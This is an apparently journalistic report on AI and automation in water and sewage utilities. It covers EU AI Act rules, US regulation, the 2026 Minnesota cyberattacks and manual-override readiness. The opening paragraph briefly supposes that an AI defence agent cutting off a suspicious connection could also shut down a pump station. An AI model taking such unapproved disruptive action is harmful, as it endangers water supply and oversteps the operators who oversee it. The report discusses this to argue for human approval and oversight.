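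AI agents carry out tasks as well as answering questions, so they need tighter limits. The agencies recommend logging each agent's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from a person's. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that Vanderbilt University and the security programme Project Franklin are training agents to defend water systems against attackers in real time. An agent that cuts off a suspicious connection could also cut off a pump station, so the developers will have to decide which actions need a person's approval.

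The surest limit is physical. The administrator of Braham, one of the Minnesota cities attacked, told the radio station WNOV (2026) that staff can change the amount of chemicals added to the water only from inside the plant. Neither an intruder nor an AI agent could change it remotely.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding, classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of water, among other services. Utilities may still use such systems, but the systems must meet requirements for accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

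The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued in May, explain how the Commission would apply this class. Software belongs to it only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous condition or triggering a safe stop. The utility using it must also be one that its government has designated as critical under a separate law. "Supply of water" includes sewage collection and treatment.

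The table applies the draft to tools like those in earlier sections, assuming a designated utility in the EU uses them. The first two rows are examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a public guide to the rules. The other three rows are inferences.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensing in a drinking-water network | Yes | The Commission's own example |
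| Forecasting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | The Commission's own example |
| Aeration control that saves energy | Probably not | It optimises the process and is not there to protect the plant |
| Ranking water mains by risk of breaking | Probably not | It resembles a gas-pipeline maintenance tool that the Commission leaves out |
| Contamination alarm | Unclear | It protects the people who drink the water more than the pipes |

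A system's risk class depends on what the software is for, not on how much it does by itself. A controller that changes the air supply every few minutes may therefore not be subject to rules that apply to a pressure sensor. The European Commission says explicitly that adding a human reviewer is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk class.

Maintenance tools are harder to classify than the table suggests. The draft counts software as a safety component if it detects worn parts whose neglect could directly cause physical harm. But it excludes the gas-pipeline tool because the pipeline's other safety systems work independently of it. The draft also tells assessors to consider whether a backup would prevent the harm, so a utility with an independent float switch in each pumping station would have a better case for exemption than one without. This seems a reasonable incentive, provided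 somebody checks that the switches work.

The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as some machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

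According to law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Many European water utilities belong to local government, so the 2030 deadline may matter most to them. The classification guidelines could also change, since the Commission's public guide still referred to the draft in September 2026.

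### Is there a gap in American rules?

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI in waterworks. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their automated equipment and prepare an emergency plan. This requirement doesn't apply to Braham, which has about 1,700 residents. States and cities can set their own rules, but a utility can generally use a machine-learning controller to run its pumps without showing a federal regulator how the controller was tested.

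Critics see this as part of a wider gap in the oversight of water technology. Westerling reports in *Minnesota Water System Attacks Prompt NAWC Call For Stronger Cybersecurity Standards* that, after the attacks, the National Association of Water Companies, which represents private utilities, called for stronger federal cybersecurity standards. Industries rarely ask for stricter rules, though large private companies could probably meet them more easily than small towns.

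The reply is that American utilities are already held to results. Drinking water has to meet legal limits and treated sewage has to meet the terms of a discharge permit, whether a person, a timer or a neural network runs the plant. South Bend's court settlement limits how much sewage may overflow and leaves the choice of software to the city. Such rules don't go out of date when the technology changes, and they spare small towns the cost of certifying every controller.

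This is a good answer for slow, measurable harm such as years of sewage overflows. It is weaker for sudden failures, because a plant that came within an hour of flooding people's basements has broken no limit. A drifting sensor can also do damage between laboratory tests, before anyone has a result to enforce. Nor does having a limit guarantee safety, since Flint had a legal limit for lead in 2014. A modest addition would be to require utilities that use closed-loop AI to show once a year that they can run without it. This would test an ability that the existing limits do not measure and leave utilities free to choose their software.

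### When the controls stopped in Minnesota

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers disrupted equipment that Minnesota water systems use for remote monitoring and control. The state's technology agency counted more than 30 "impacted" systems. The agency used the word to mean that investigators had confirmed malicious activity, not that every community had lost service, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). As far as the cities have reported, no AI was running these systems, so the events show what happens when operators lose automation, which is a simpler problem than automation that gives wrong instructions.

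Braham was hit hardest of the cities that have spoken publicly. On Monday morning an operator noticed that the water tower needed filling but the well was not running. There was power but no controls, the mayor said in MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). Stengle and Tucker (2026) report that for a time the city could supply only the water in its tower, and it asked residents to use less. Staff took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within about an hour and a half. The city said the attack had not damaged the plant or affected water quality.

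In Plymouth, 14 lift stations, which pump sewage uphill, went offline at about 12.30 on Monday morning. Two water towers also stopped sending pressure readings. Crews disconnected the systems from outside networks and drove to the stations and towers to check them, and the city brought in extra staff. They restored communications on Tuesday afternoon, according to the City of Plymouth. Its *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reports no effect on water levels or quality.

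The city's public works director said in CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that sewage could have reached basements if the stations had stopped pumping and nobody had noticed quickly. The accounts don't make clear whether any pumps stopped or the stations only lost communications. The difference matters because staff only need to visit a station that is still pumping on its own level switch, but someone has to start one that has stopped.

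Maple Plain lost some of its automated controls too. Staff switched to contingency procedures and monitored the system around the clock. The mayor declared a local emergency, which ended two days later. The City of Maple Plain (2026) says that drinking water was never interrupted. South St. Paul also ran its system manually, according to WNOV.

People took over successfully in all four cities, with one short interruption to the supply. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a success rate, because the state treats the names of the other affected systems as nonpublic and a city that coped well has more reason to talk about it. Results outside Minnesota may have been worse. McLaughlin reports that Clayton County, Georgia, issued a brief boil-water advisory after a pump station failed during the same wave of attacks.

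### Ordinary failures did more harm

Two weeks before the attack, Maple Plain had a more serious incident that involved no attackers. The radio link between the treatment plant and a site with a water tower and a well failed, and the alarms that should have reported the failure were disabled. The system lost pressure, and the city advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Laboratory tests found no bacteria. The City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026) summarises the investigation.

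The city's staff had presumably run the system by hand many times before, but on 11 July they couldn't do so until they knew that something was wrong. The second failure may have gone better partly because the city had made some corrections by the time of the attack, and everyone had a fresh memory of what a lost connection could do.

A safety measure contributed to a water system failure in three other suburbs near Minneapolis. A computer problem in Golden Valley stopped the cities' water systems from communicating, and two water towers closed off as a precaution. The usual backup tower was out of service for planned maintenance. Residents of all three suburbs had to boil their water or buy it, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory*. Closing may be the safe choice for a single tower, but closing both left the cities without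 enough water in reserve. A utility therefore has to test what happens when several pieces of equipment move to their safe positions at once while another is out of service.

### How long a crew has

The time available to take over depends mostly on storage. If a sewage station has room for V gallons before it backs up and Q gallons flow in each minute, a crew has:

t = V / Q

Suppose each of 14 stations has room for 6,000 gallons and receives 100 gallons a minute. If all the pumps stop, the crews have an hour before the stations fill. If each visit takes 30 minutes including the drive, two crews would need three and a half hours to reach all 14, and the city would need seven crews to finish within the hour. Giving each station a level switch that starts the pump without an outside signal would be much cheaper.

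Operators have more time with drinking water. A town of 1,700 people who each use 100 gallons a day will empty a tower holding 60,000 gallons in about eight and a half hours. If everyone cuts their use by a third, the water lasts nearly 13 hours. A request like Braham's is part of manual operation because it gives the operator more time to find the fault.

These figures are invented, but any utility can do the same calculation with its own. It should use the wettest hour for sewage and the hottest afternoon for drinking water, since an average day would overstate the margin.

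### Who will run the plant by hand?

After the attack, Braham kept its plant disconnected from the internet. Its public works department has two people, and *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026) quotes the mayor as saying they could no longer change anything "unless you are physically there inside the plant". Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people before allowing for holidays and sickness. Two people can manage an emergency and then make regular visits, but they cannot replace automation that monitors the plant all night.

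In *Protecting utilities, never finished, never enough* (Schuldt, 2026), the utilities director of New Ulm, a Minnesota city that escaped the attack, says the city could also switch to manual operation, but that doing without remote monitoring permanently would require more employees and cost more. He also warns that manual control might not help if a pump motor had already burned out. McLaughlin reports that Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association keeps remote technology out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

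There is little evidence on whether operators who rely on AI lose the skill to work without it. CISA and its partners warn that they may, but cite no measurements. The French plants used more electricity with their software switched off, but this is only weak evidence of lost skill. The drills in Cincinnati timed how long staff took to investigate alarms, rather than how long they took to run the network by hand.

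The success in Minnesota may not last. Many experienced operators learned their work before so much of it was automated. Bonnie Keeler, who directs the University of Minnesota's water centre, lists an ageing workforce among the problems cities face. As these operators retire, their replacements may know the plant mainly from its screens. A manual procedure that worked in 2026 could then fail in 2036, even if the valves and written instructions are the same.

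### What an override needs

A stop button is only one part of a usable override. The table lists five things an operator needs, each with a test a utility could run.

| Need | What it means at a plant | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The operator on duty may switch the software off without asking a manager, and nobody punishes a reasonable decision | Ask the night shift what they are allowed to do, and compare the answers with the written rules |
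| Time | Storage lasts longer than it takes to notice the fault, travel to the site and act | Time a real journey at night and compare it with V / Q |
| Independent readings | At least one measurement does not pass through the suspect sensor, network or software | Cover the main screen and ask the operator to find the tank level |
| Working manual controls | Switches and valves at the site work without the software or the network | Run each pump from its own panel, including the standby |
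| Practice | Several people have done it recently, including the newest | Run a shift by hand, and record what went wrong |

Each of these depends on the others. An operator with full authority but no independent reading has no good reason to reject what the screen shows. Spare time doesn't help if the only person who can start the pump by hand is away.

The agencies suggest that staff learn to check AI output against simple independent readings of vibration, temperature or voltage, and with their own senses. A person standing beside a tank can see that it is full, whatever level the software is using. Nobody can see ammonium or lead in water, so the plant needs a laboratory sample or a second instrument to check them.

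Practice should cover both a loss of automation and a false reading. In one drill, the utility switches the automation off without warning, much as the attack did, and times the recovery. In the other, the automation stays on, but a trainer uses a simulator to make one level reading drift slowly downwards. The operators in Braham knew that something was wrong because the well had stopped. Nothing stops in the second drill, so the utility should record how long it takes anyone to question the reading.
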